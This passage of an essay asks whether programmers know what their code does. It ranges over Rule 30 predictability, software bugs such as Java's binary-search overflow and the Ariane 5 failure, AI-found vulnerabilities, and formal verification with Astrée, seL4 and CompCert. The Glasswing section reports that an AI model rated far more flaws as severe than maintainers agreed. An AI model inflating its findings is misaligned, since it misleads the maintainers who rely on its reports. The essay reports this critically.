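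They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30, and did not know whether the reason was limited computing power or something deeper. The 240 include Rule 110, which they considered the only one of the 256 proven irreducible. Its coarse version always predicts correctly but gives almost no information. Rule 110 never produces the five cells white, black, white, black, white, so that group can appear only in the starting row. If a large cell is black for that group and white for every other, all the large cells are white from the first coarse step onwards. *Prediction* (2010) therefore goes too far in describing Rule 110 as "relatively simple and predictable" from a coarse-grained perspective.

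When Israeli and Goldenfeld's method succeeds, people can know that the coarse prediction will hold for every starting row and every number of steps, because there are finitely many combinations of three neighbouring large cells and checking them all proves the coarse rule. Zenil and colleagues doubted whether anyone can know this. Their doubt is more reasonable for Rule 30, where the search found no coarse rule to check.

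In *Mastering Uncertainty*, the physicist Didier Sornette (2025) objects much more strongly, calling the message of irreducibility "misleading" because predictability depends on the level of description. The molecules in a room move chaotically, but the air as a whole follows the gas law pV = nRT, which relates its pressure, volume, amount and temperature. He concludes that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the variables that matter.

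This is convincing for air, because pressure averages over so many molecules that their individual deviations cancel. In programs, deviations often don't cancel. A single binary digit can decide whether a bank's computer makes a payment, and an approximately correct SHA-256 fingerprint is useless. Wolfram also accepted in 1985 that people may find questions with simpler answers. He and Sornette therefore disagree mainly about how often the questions people need to ask have simple answers, which varies from one program to another.

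### What people can predict about Rule 30

Even Rule 30, for which nobody has found a coarse rule, has some properties that anyone can predict from its code. Each new cell depends only on the three cells above it, and three white cells produce a white one, so the pattern can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction. After 1,000 steps, every cell more than 1,000 places from the start must be white. A maker who needed to keep the pattern out of a distant region would know exactly how long the program could safely run.

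Some individual cells are also easy to predict. Each row of the pattern ends on the right with a black cell. The cell just inside that edge is directly below the previous row's edge cell, so it takes the opposite colour to the cell above and to its left, which was the cell just inside the edge one row earlier. This cell is black in row 1, so its colour alternates from there, black in every odd row and white in every even row, including row 1,000,000.

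Researchers have extended this to other diagonals parallel to the right-hand edge. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) shows that, once a suitable description of a diagonal is known, finding a distant cell on it takes time proportional only to the number of digits in n. This is much like the shortcut for Rule 90, but it does not solve the problem of the centre column, which crosses a new diagonal at every step and so keeps needing new descriptions.

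Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns in Rule 30 can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) adds that if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column settles permanently into a single colour. In Rule 90, by contrast, if the starting row has one black cell on each side of the centre, the pattern stays symmetrical, so the cells above left and above right of the centre always match and the centre stays white for ever.

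The probability that a cell is black can be predictable even when its colour is not. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) concludes that if a fair coin toss decides the colour of each cell in the starting row, every later cell is black with a probability of exactly one half. Its proof uses a lemma that is false as stated, because it allows the two things being combined to depend on each other. The conclusion is still correct, because flipping the coin for the starting cell t places to the left of a given cell always flips that cell's colour after t steps, whatever the other coins show. This result does not predict what happens from a single black cell, because that starting row is not random.

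### Irreducibility and agency

Some recent writers have moved from claiming that nobody can predict a system's behaviour without running it to claiming that the system acts for itself. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that a genuinely autonomous system must be unpredictable from outside. His autonomous agent has internal states, takes actions that outside stimuli do not fully determine, and reads and changes its environment. He argues that if such an agent can pursue arbitrary goals, it must be able to carry out any computation, so some questions about its future are undecidable and some of its behaviour is irreducible.

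The argument has serious gaps. To show that an autonomous agent can carry out any computation, Azadi chooses an agent's internal rules so that it imitates a universal machine. This shows only that some agents that fit his definition are universal. A thermostat that stores yesterday's temperatures and uses them to adjust the heating seems to meet the three conditions, yet it is a very limited computer. Adding "arbitrary goals" to the conditions excludes the thermostat, but only by putting the required computing power into the goals.

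His formal definition of irreducibility also fails. It counts a process as irreducible only if the shortest program that produces the process's output from its input is about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own code produces that output, and the code stays the same length however long it runs. Rule 30 takes a few lines to write and can run for a billion steps, so it would not be irreducible on this definition, and neither would any other process with an unlimited running time.

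Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, refuses to infer agency from computational difficulty. He starts from a separate account of free action, which requires, among other things, that earlier causes leave the choice open and that the agent is its source. He then asks what would follow for computation, using further premises that he does not claim to prove for human decisions. He also contrasts several weaker claims. Seth Lloyd uses limits on prediction to explain why decision makers have the impression of free will. Krumm and Mueller require more than irreducibility before they call a process the source of its behaviour. Anything that reproduces the behaviour must also roughly reproduce the structure of the process. Christian List's account of free will in AI requires intentions, alternatives and control, but not unpredictability.

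Ordinary examples support treating agency and irreducibility as separate properties. Few people would call Rule 30 an agent, even if someone proved that its outcome can be learned only by running it. A judge who has refused every bribe for thirty years is easy to predict, but people who know her still think she makes her own decisions.

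## Software bugs as evidence that programmers do not know what their code does

Unlike Rule 30 and the six-state Turing machines, which few people will ever need to predict, ordinary software usually surprises its makers because they made a mistake or never checked what it would do. They could have worked it out, sometimes in a few minutes with a pencil. The resulting bugs are evidence about step 4 of the five-step inference, the claim that makers know the outcome because they can work it out.

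### Wilkes and the first programs

Maurice Wilkes led the Cambridge University team that built the EDSAC, one of the first computers to store its program in its own memory, which first ran in May 1949. In his memoir, which *The Discovery of Debugging* quotes, Wilkes wrote that by June people had begun to realise that getting a program right was harder than it had seemed. He was walking between the EDSAC room and the machine that punched programs onto tape when it struck him that he would spend "a good part of the remainder of my life" finding errors in his own programs.

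The errors in Wilkes's program were simple. According to Dr. Dobb's Journal (1999), some instructions were in the wrong order and others were missing, and he had apparently checked neither the written version nor the punched one. He could have found each error by reading the program. Lovelace had expected fewer mistakes once people had to work out only the operations and not the numerical results, but Wilkes found the operations alone hard to get right. An early warning to programmers, quoted alongside his recollection, was that it was "rare for a program to work correctly the first time it is tried".

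### The conference at Garmisch

Programs soon grew far too large for one person to check by reading. NATO's Science Committee held a conference on the problem at Garmisch, West Germany, from 7 to 11 October 1968. Naur and Randell (1969) edited its report, *Software Engineering*. In *Dijkstra's Crisis*, the historian Haigh (2010) recounts the standard story, in which people who had never met were shocked to find the same troubles in many kinds of software and agreed that a "software crisis" was raging.

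The phrase covered several complaints. K-State's textbook page *The Software Crisis* lists late or over-budget projects, programs that wasted memory, and software that failed to meet its requirements. Lateness and cost are weak evidence of whether programmers know what their code does, since a team may understand a program perfectly and still have too few people to finish it. A remark by one participant, J. W. Graham, reprinted in a later book from the publisher Manning, is more relevant. He complained that people spent years and huge sums on a system that was "not well understood to start with", only to find that it did not work as they had expected. He compared this to building a whole aeroplane, pushing it off a cliff, watching it crash and starting again.

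Nobody at Garmisch measured how common such failures were, and the word "crisis" suited people who wanted programming to become a branch of engineering. But the complaint has lasted. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Brian Randell, one of the report's editors, writes that packaged software has been very successful, while some large systems built for a single customer still have problems much like those of 1968. One likely reason is that a popular package has millions of users to report bugs, while a system built for one customer has far fewer.

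### What a passed test shows

At a second NATO conference, in Rome in October 1969, the American computer scientist Alan Perlis argued that a number of well-chosen test cases would be enough to test a program fully. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra replied, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The conference report, *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), includes the exchange.

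Dijkstra's point is partly logical. One wrong answer proves that a program is wrong, but a right answer proves only that it is right for that input. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, he accepted that there are exceptions. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, someone who tests all of them has proved it correct. The difficulty is how many there are. Computers often store whole numbers as rows of 32 binary digits, so one such number has 2^32 possible values. Suppose a machine can run and check a billion cases a second:

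| Input to the function | Possible cases | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | about 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 585 years |
| Three 32-bit numbers | 2^96, about 7.9 × 10^28 | about 2.5 trillion years |

A million machines working together could finish the second row in about five hours, but the third row would still take 2.5 million years. Most programs take far more input than three numbers, and many also store results from earlier runs, which multiplies the number of cases again. Testers also need an independent way to know the right answers.

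Testing a sample takes much less time than testing every input, but it easily misses rare faults. If a program with two 32-bit inputs fails for one pair in a billion, it fails for about 18 billion pairs. A million random tests would have only about one chance in a thousand of hitting any of them.

Perlis could answer that good testers do not choose inputs at random. If a program treats all positive numbers alike, testing one may be enough. However, the tester has to know that the program treats them alike, and a list of outputs can't establish that, so someone has to read the code and reason about it.

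Dijkstra's arithmetic therefore shows a limit on what programmers can predict from a program's outputs, but they can also read its code. If a programmer wrote a line specifically to return the wrong answer for one pair of numbers, random testing would almost certainly miss it, but anyone who read the line would see the problem at once. To show that programmers do not know what their code does, we also need bugs that survived careful reading.

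### An average that came out negative

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the part that remains. A person can look up a name in a printed telephone directory in the same way, opening it halfway and discarding the half that cannot contain the name. In outline, the program is:

```
1   low  = 0
2   high = number of entries - 1
3   while low <= high:
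4       mid = (low + high) / 2, without the fraction
5       if entry[mid] is too small:   low  = mid + 1
6       if entry[mid] is too large:   high = mid - 1
7       if entry[mid] is the target:  report mid and stop
8   report "not found"
```

Lines 1 and 2 mark the first and last positions where the target could be, counting from zero. Line 4 picks the position halfway between them. Lines 5 and 6 discard the half that cannot contain the target, and line 7 ends the search if the program has found the target. In a list of seven entries with the target at position 5, the program first checks position 3, moves low up to 4, and then checks position 5. With a billion entries, it needs about thirty checks.

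Joshua Bloch wrote the version in Java's widely used standard library. In *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006), he reported that line 4 was wrong. Java's ordinary whole numbers have 32 binary digits, one of which distinguishes negative numbers from the rest, so the largest is 2,147,483,647. If a sum is larger than that, Java subtracts 2^32 and continues with the negative result. Programmers call this an overflow.

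In a search of a list of 1.5 billion entries whose target is near the end, low starts at 0 and high at 1,499,999,999, so mid is 749,999,999. The entry there is too small, so line 5 sets low to 750,000,000. When line 4 runs again, low + high should be 2,249,999,999, which is over the limit. Java stores −2,044,967,297 instead and halves it, so mid is −1,022,483,648. No entry has a negative position, so the program stops with an error. If the target had been in the first half of the list, no sum would have passed the limit and the search would have worked.

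The fault can appear only in lists of more than about a billion entries, and it stayed in the Java library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The same line had been in print even longer, in *Programming Pearls* (1986) by Jon Bentley, who had taught Bloch about binary search at university. Bentley proved the program correct in the book and then tested it. He wrote that the line set the middle position to the average of the other two, which is true of whole numbers in mathematics but not of the numbers a computer stores when they are large enough.

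*A survey of binary search* reports that people have since argued about whether the bug lies in the algorithm or in the machine's number type. The search method is sound, and so is Bentley's proof if numbers have no upper limit. But the program that computers ran was wrong, and a proof about the machine's arithmetic would have exposed the mistake.

The bug is fixed if line 4 adds half the difference between high and low to low. No step of the calculation then exceeds high, and in the example mid is correctly 1,124,999,999. Bloch also gave other versions, and one of them, for the language C, was wrong too. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader at Nokia pointed out that the C standard does not define what happens when an addition of this kind overflows. He had already written that programmers could only "strongly suspect" that the repaired search was free of bugs. A later quiz in Communications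 of the ACM showed readers a series of versions of binary search, and the first five were incorrect.

Bentley and Bloch had everything they needed to predict this program's behaviour. The code is a few lines long, the rules of Java's arithmetic are public, and the calculation that reveals the error takes a minute. Neither they nor their readers had done that calculation, because nothing about taking an average seemed to need checking.

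### The first flight of Ariane 5

In larger systems, several kinds of ignorance can combine. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, a unit with its own computer that measured the rocket's movements and sent the main computer data on which way the rocket was pointing.

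The unit calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. During the flight the value exceeded this limit, and the conversion failed. The engineers had known that such conversions could fail, and had protected four of the seven variables they identified as at risk. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, and because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was not true of the horizontal value.

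The failed conversion did not have to destroy the rocket. The unit could have kept sending its best estimate of the rocket's orientation, but it was required to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. The people who wrote that requirement had random equipment faults in mind, and for those it is sensible to turn off the broken unit and use the spare. The supplier's code met the requirement, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem.

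Essentially the same software had flown safely on Ariane 4, whose early path kept the horizontal value well below the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The calculation that failed served only to align the unit before launch. The engineers of earlier Ariane rockets had let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could quickly restart a countdown halted at the last moment, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but its engineers kept the software the same as Ariane 4's.

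The remaining cause was how the parts worked together. The rocket carried a spare reference unit, which protected against a random fault in the active unit but not against a mistake in the code, because both units ran identical software on almost identical measurements. The spare failed first, and the active unit failed about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent the main computer a pattern of digits meant for diagnosing faults. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

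Someone who had studied every line of the alignment code could therefore have missed most of this. The behaviour of a fully specified program depends on its input as well as its code, and the makers were wrong about the input. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit with that flight path.

But the failure was predictable. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual flight path, and it failed in the same way. The board concluded that a similar test with simulated measurements before the launch would have exposed the problem. The first three steps of the inference therefore held for Ariane 5, since the makers had the code, could have worked out the outcome, and had time to do so. They did not know the outcome because, in the board's words, nobody had "analysed or fully understood" what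 values the variable could take after lift-off.

### Old flaws in much-read code

Programmers have better tools now than in 1996. Fuzzing tools, for example, automatically test software with millions of varied inputs. Many widely used programs are also open source, so anyone can read their code. Since early 2026, AI systems have been finding flaws that both fuzzing and human readers had missed.

In April, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without revealing the problem. Tests can miss such a flaw when the line works for nearly every combination of values and fails for only a few. Java programs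 must have run line 4 of the binary search far more often before its flaw was reported in 2006.

People who find bugs have an interest in making them sound impressive, so the maintainers' accounts are a useful check. OpenBSD (2026) published a fix on 25 March, with a notice that certain invalid network packets "could crash the kernel", the core of the operating system. heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* (2026) reports that the fix took three lines of code, and questions whether the flaw was as dramatic as Anthropic made it seem. The flaw's age matters more here than its severity, because it was in the code for 27 years even though OpenBSD's programmers care unusually strongly about such mistakes.

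Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the most detailed account. Version 150 of the Firefox web browser contained fixes for 271 security bugs that the model had found. Among the bugs Mozilla describes from its wider work with AI models, one was 15 years old and another was 20. Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Most of these bugs had presumably been there all along, and the monthly count rose because people were looking harder.

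The total for all open-source software is less certain. Anthropic (2026) states on its disclosure dashboard that its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, which had fixed 629 of them. In May, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) copied from the same dashboard, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had fixed 97.

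These numbers call for some caution. Anthropic sent the more serious-looking findings for review first, so the share that reviewers confirmed may not hold for the rest. It reported 3,225 of the flaws directly to maintainers without this outside check. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck describes comparing the dashboard in September with Anthropic's detailed list of findings. The dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws, but the list included only 202. Where both ratings were available, the model had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 per cent. Five reports about curl, a program for transferring data, contained only one real vulnerability. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people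 to trust its figures without releasing the details.

Even the 629 fixes show that the people who wrote and reviewed important programs had missed a great deal, though not that the behaviour was unknowable. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bugs that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argued that the defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. He may be right that they are finite, but Dijkstra's point also applies to AI reviewers. If a search finds nothing more, there may be no bugs left, or the reviewer may be unable to see those that remain. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found all the bugs.

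### Blaming the programmer

Defenders of the no-surprises view can reply that the machine did nothing wrong in any of these cases. It added two numbers according to Java's rules, or shut down a processor as instructed, and the mistake was the programmer's. This is true, and these bugs don't refute the source claim, because people write a program's wrong lines as well as its right ones. Samuel accepted this when he endorsed Wiener's remark about machines embodying human stupidities.

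But blaming Bloch for the mistake implies that he did not know what his program would do with a large list. If he had known that his average could come out negative, he would have written a different line. The case is stronger because the machine ran the code correctly, which rules out a faulty circuit and leaves Bloch's mistaken belief about the code as the only source of the error.

Even if a competent programmer would have foreseen these bugs, it does not follow that their makers did. Some bugs come from carelessness, and Wilkes's missing instructions may be among them. The Ariane engineers are harder to call careless. Several partner organisations had jointly approved the decision to leave the variable unprotected, and the board praised the general quality of their work. It noted that reviews in a project of that size deal successfully with thousands of potential failures. Bentley's mistake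 is more excusable still, because a list of a billion entries was inconceivable to programmers in the 1980s.

Not every bug is a surprise, however. Developers keep lists of known faults they have not yet fixed, and these are not evidence of ignorance. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent the maintainers of hundreds of projects thousands of reports about flaws that were still unfixed. Maintainers who had read a correct report knew what their program would do but had not yet made it do what they wanted. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to prepare fixes.

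Programmers can predict a great deal about what their code does, even when it has bugs. A list of bugs leaves out everything that worked, and Firefox displays most web pages as its makers expect. But having written the program is not enough to tell them which of their expectations are wrong.

The Ariane programme had treated software as correct until someone found a fault. That policy would be reasonable if writing a program were enough to know what it does. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board favoured the opposite rule, that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct.

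## The case that programs can be built so that their behaviour is known

The Ariane board's rule puts the burden of proof on a program's makers. They can meet it through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the program satisfies its requirement on every permitted input. Such a proof is possible because "programs are just mathematics in the end", as Klein writes in *Correct OS kernel?*.

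Defenders of this approach think that not understanding one's own program is a choice. Rice's theorem concerns all programs at once, but a programmer who cannot explain why a particular loop stops can replace it with one that is easier to explain.

### Adding up a list

Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, but he had already described a way to avoid some surprises. In a talk at Cambridge in June 1949, he proposed that programmers attach assertions to points in a program so that someone else could check them one at a time. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed similar ideas into a general method in the late 1960s.

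The method uses three kinds of assertion. A precondition states what must be true before the program starts, and a postcondition states what must be true when it finishes. A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time the machine reaches the start of the loop, however many rounds it has completed. This program adds up a list of n numbers, counting positions from zero:

```
1   total = 0
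2   i = 0
3   while i < n:
4       total = total + entry[i]
5       i = i + 1
6   report total
```

The precondition is that the list has n entries, where n is zero or more. The postcondition is that total equals the sum of all n entries. The invariant is that i is between 0 and n, and total equals the sum of the first i entries. The proof has four parts:

1. When the machine first reaches line 3, i and total are both 0. The sum of no entries is 0, so the invariant holds.
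2. Suppose it holds at the start of some round. The machine has just checked that i is less than n, so entry[i] exists. Line 4 adds this entry, which makes total the sum of the first i + 1 entries, and line 5 raises i by 1. So total is again the sum of the first i entries, and i is still at most n.
3. The loop ends only when i is no longer less than n. By the invariant i is at most n, so it must equal n, and total is the sum of the whole list.
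4. The number n − i starts at n and falls by 1 in every round. The loop ends when it reaches 0, so there are exactly n rounds.

The proof covers lists of every length, which testing could not do. It does not give the sum of a particular list, so a programmer who wants that still has to run the program. But the makers do know that the proved property holds, so verification establishes step 4 of the five-step inference for that property.

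The proof also assumes that numbers have no upper limit, the assumption behind Bentley's error. In Java, a billion entries of 3 would overflow the total. To repair the proof, the programmer adds a precondition that every running total fits the machine's number format, and whoever uses the program must then make sure the precondition holds.

The proof would fail at part 4 for the triple-and-add-one program, because nobody has found a quantity that falls in every round whatever the starting number. A maker who needs a guarantee that the program stops should therefore not use that loop.

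### Languages in which every program stops

Some languages prevent the problem by permitting only loops that must end. For example, a language might allow "do this n times", where the machine works out n before the loop starts, but not "repeat until you reach 1". Similarly, in Coq, the proof checker that the bbchallenge collaboration used, a function may call itself only on a smaller piece of its input, so the calls must end.

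Such a language cannot express every program that always stops. For example, it cannot express its own interpreter, a program that runs any other program in the language. If it could, someone could use the interpreter to build a program like Contrary that, given its own code, would have to return one more than it returns.

A guarantee of stopping is also fairly weak. A program that does something 2^1000 times will stop, but too late for anyone to see the result. Other questions about behaviour remain undecidable even in languages that guarantee stopping. For example, a program can read a number k, run a given Turing machine for k steps, and print 7 if the machine has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but anyone who could tell whether it prints 7 for some k would know whether the Turing machine halts.

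### Analysers that err on one side

A sound analyser is a program that examines code and reports every possible error of a certain kind, but sometimes also reports errors that cannot occur. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes one for programs written in C. Astrée looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading beyond the end of a list, or producing a number too large to store.

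Astrée avoids running the program on every input by calculating ranges that are certain to contain each value. If a program divides 1 by X and the analyser has established only that X lies between 0 and 100, it has to raise an alarm, even if X is never 0 when the division happens. In one of the school's examples, a program records in B whether X is 0, and divides only if B is false. Astrée avoids a false alarm here because it keeps track of the connection between B and X, which separate ranges would lose.

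False alarms can make an analyser useless in practice, because somebody has to investigate each one. If a program has 100,000 operations and the analyser wrongly reports 1 per cent of them, engineers face a thousand false alarms. Astrée's designers reduced false alarms by specialising the analyser for control software that repeats one cycle of reading sensors and setting outputs. It does not accept programs that contain functions that call themselves or that request extra memory while running.

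In November 2003, Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors. It analysed the 132,000 lines of C in 80 minutes on a PC and raised no false alarms. Airbus then used an extended version on the A380's flight-control software before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005. Cousot (2007), one of Astrée's designers, put that software at about a million lines.

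In *Astrée*, the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe what a user has to do to reach zero alarms. They analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines with Astrée, and each run took about six hours. The first run produced 467 alarms. The engineers traced many of them to one frequently used piece of code, for which Astrée's ranges grew far too wide. Astrée's developers supplied an option that made the approximation more precise, which reduced the count to 327. The engineers then marked a place where Astrée should consider each possible value of a variable separately, which left 11 alarms.

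At least one of those 11 alarms was real. The program checked that two inputs were large enough and then divided by their sum. But the inputs came from outside and could change at any moment, and nothing in the code ruled out both falling to zero between the check and the division. A person reading the code could easily think the check was sufficient. Delmas and Souyris report that they eventually eliminated all the alarms.

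The method has had less success with programs whose parts run at the same time and can interrupt one another. According to *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency ANR, a version called AstréeA could analyse 1.6 million lines of such aircraft software after four years of work, but still raised many alarms.

A program without run-time errors may still steer an aircraft the wrong way. The analyser's result also depends on the range that users specify for every input from the outside world. A sound analyser for the programming language used in Ariane 5 could have flagged the conversion that destroyed the rocket, but not if the engineers had entered the speeds of Ariane 4.

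### seL4

Makers who want to prove more than the absence of crashes usually have to write a proof alongside the code. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a proof that seL4's C code does only what a formal requirement allows. They claimed that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation".

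The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract is the requirement, which sets out the effect of each request an application can make. The second is a detailed design, which the team first wrote as a working prototype, and the third is the C code. The team proved that the design allows everything the C code can do, and that the requirement allows everything the design can do. The kernel therefore meets the requirement whatever requests an application sends, including malicious ones. The proof also shows that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

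The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers about 7,500, and 600 lines of lower-level code that it does not cover. The proof is about 200,000 lines long. Trustworthy Systems, the group that develops seL4, estimates that it would fill 3,500 sheets of A4 and make a stack half a metre high. Klein and colleagues break down the effort as follows:

| Part of the work | Person-years |
|---|---|
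| Writing the requirement | about 0.3 |
| Designing and coding the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 |
| General tools and libraries for the proof | 9 |

They expected a second kernel of this kind to need about 6 person-years of proof, because the tools already existed. Changes to a kernel required additional work. One simple new feature took a day to write and less than a week to verify, but a group of large features, such as handling interrupts, took between 1.5 and 2 person-years to verify.

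Before the team began serious work on the proof about the C code, students had used the kernel in several projects and other programmers had started adapting it to another processor. This work uncovered 16 defects, and the proof then uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design, though some of these could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The makers, though careful, had been wrong about their own short program in more than a hundred places, and they found out because they could not complete the proof with those errors in the code.

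The team also made the kernel easier to verify by limiting what it does. It runs on a single processor, keeps interrupts off most of the time, and leaves many decisions about memory to other programs. So the guarantee covers a small kernel that experts designed to be verified, and the applications running on it can still be full of bugs.

### CompCert and the random programs

A proof about C code is of limited use if the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, makes mistakes. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler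 had probably made a mistake.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project in which researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning. At first this included CompCert, a compiler that had been partly proved correct. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in an early stage of translation that the proof did not cover, and its main developer later extended the proof to more of that stage. Two others arose because CompCert's formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

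By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, although Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time looking for them. Its verified part had none of the bugs they had found in the corresponding part of every other compiler. Because the same search had found errors in every other compiler, its failure to find any in CompCert is strong evidence that CompCert's proof made a difference, though it does not prove that there were none.

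### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for mistakes that proofs had missed. They studied three verified research prototypes, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent when messages get lost or machines fail. They found 16 bugs:

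- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's server assumed that one reading of the network would always deliver a client's whole request. If only part of a request had arrived, the server crashed.
- Two were in the requirements. IronFleet's did not demand that the system carry out each request only once, even if the network delivers it twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.
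- Three were in the verification tools. One tool stopped reading the prover's output too early, so if the prover crashed, the tool reported that the program was correct.

Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified prototypes for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, but none were in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Protocol bugs are common even in mature unverified systems. Three prototypes are a small sample, but where the makers had a proof, they seem to have known what their program did, and they were wrong mostly about its surroundings. The parts connecting the program to those surroundings ran to only a few hundred lines, short enough to test thoroughly, and a set of tests the researchers built detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

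The IronFleet case is harder to classify. Its developers replied that they had known about the omission and had not taken the requirement to mean that each request must be carried out exactly once. They added a comment to the code explaining this. A programmer who assumed otherwise might still build a payment system on IronFleet that charged some customers twice, and no proof about IronFleet would reveal the misunderstanding.

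Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their result shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the requirement. They answer that the requirement is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice its bugs. This answer is good for seL4 and even better for the list program, whose requirement fits in a sentence, but it is weaker for a tax program, whose requirement includes much of the tax code.

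### Proofs that nobody reads

The most famous attack on verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), came before any of these projects. Alan Perlis, whom Dijkstra had answered in Rome, and his two colleagues argued that mathematicians do not trust a theorem merely because somebody has published a proof. Mathematicians also discuss the proof, simplify it, use it elsewhere and find its mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and another mathematician found the flaw eleven years later. The paper argued that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody will read them this way, so people must believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all", and it concluded that verification was "bound to fail".

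Readers argued about this in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). One denied that "a general election" could decide whether a theorem was correct. Another, Harvey Abramson, asked who would verify the verifying program. His worry is reasonable because verification tools can have bugs too. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) notes that Csmith can find bugs in analysers as well as compilers.

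Machine-checked proofs answer much of the objection. Nobody has to read the 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, because a small, simple program can check every step. People still have to trust this checker, but it is short enough for many to examine, and they use it on thousands of other proofs. They can therefore apply the social process that De Millo and colleagues described to the checker and the requirement instead of to each proof. The four-colour theorem, their own example of a proof that went wrong, now has a machine-checked proof of about 60,000 lines.

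They were wrong that verification was bound to fail, but they also warned that real programs keep changing and have complicated requirements, and these are still the main reasons most software has no proof. Richard Hill, a software manager who agreed with them, wrote to the journal that he would rather have "a program with two bugs now than a perfect program next year". The defenders of verification may be right that developers choose not to know how their programs will behave, but for many programs that choice is sensible.

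In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof can establish facts about a program as a mathematical object, but a running computer is a physical object, and only experiments can test whether its circuits behave as the mathematics assumes.

Fetzer was right about this, and verifiers can agree with him. Klein and colleagues write that verification "can never be absolute", and their 2009 assumptions included a correct compiler and correct hardware. Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports a proof that the machine instructions do what the C code requires, so the guarantee no longer depends on the compiler. A proof will always have to assume that the hardware works correctly. But the no-surprises view also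 assumes that the machine follows its code, so doubt about the hardware counts as much against that view as against a proof.

### Proofs written by AI

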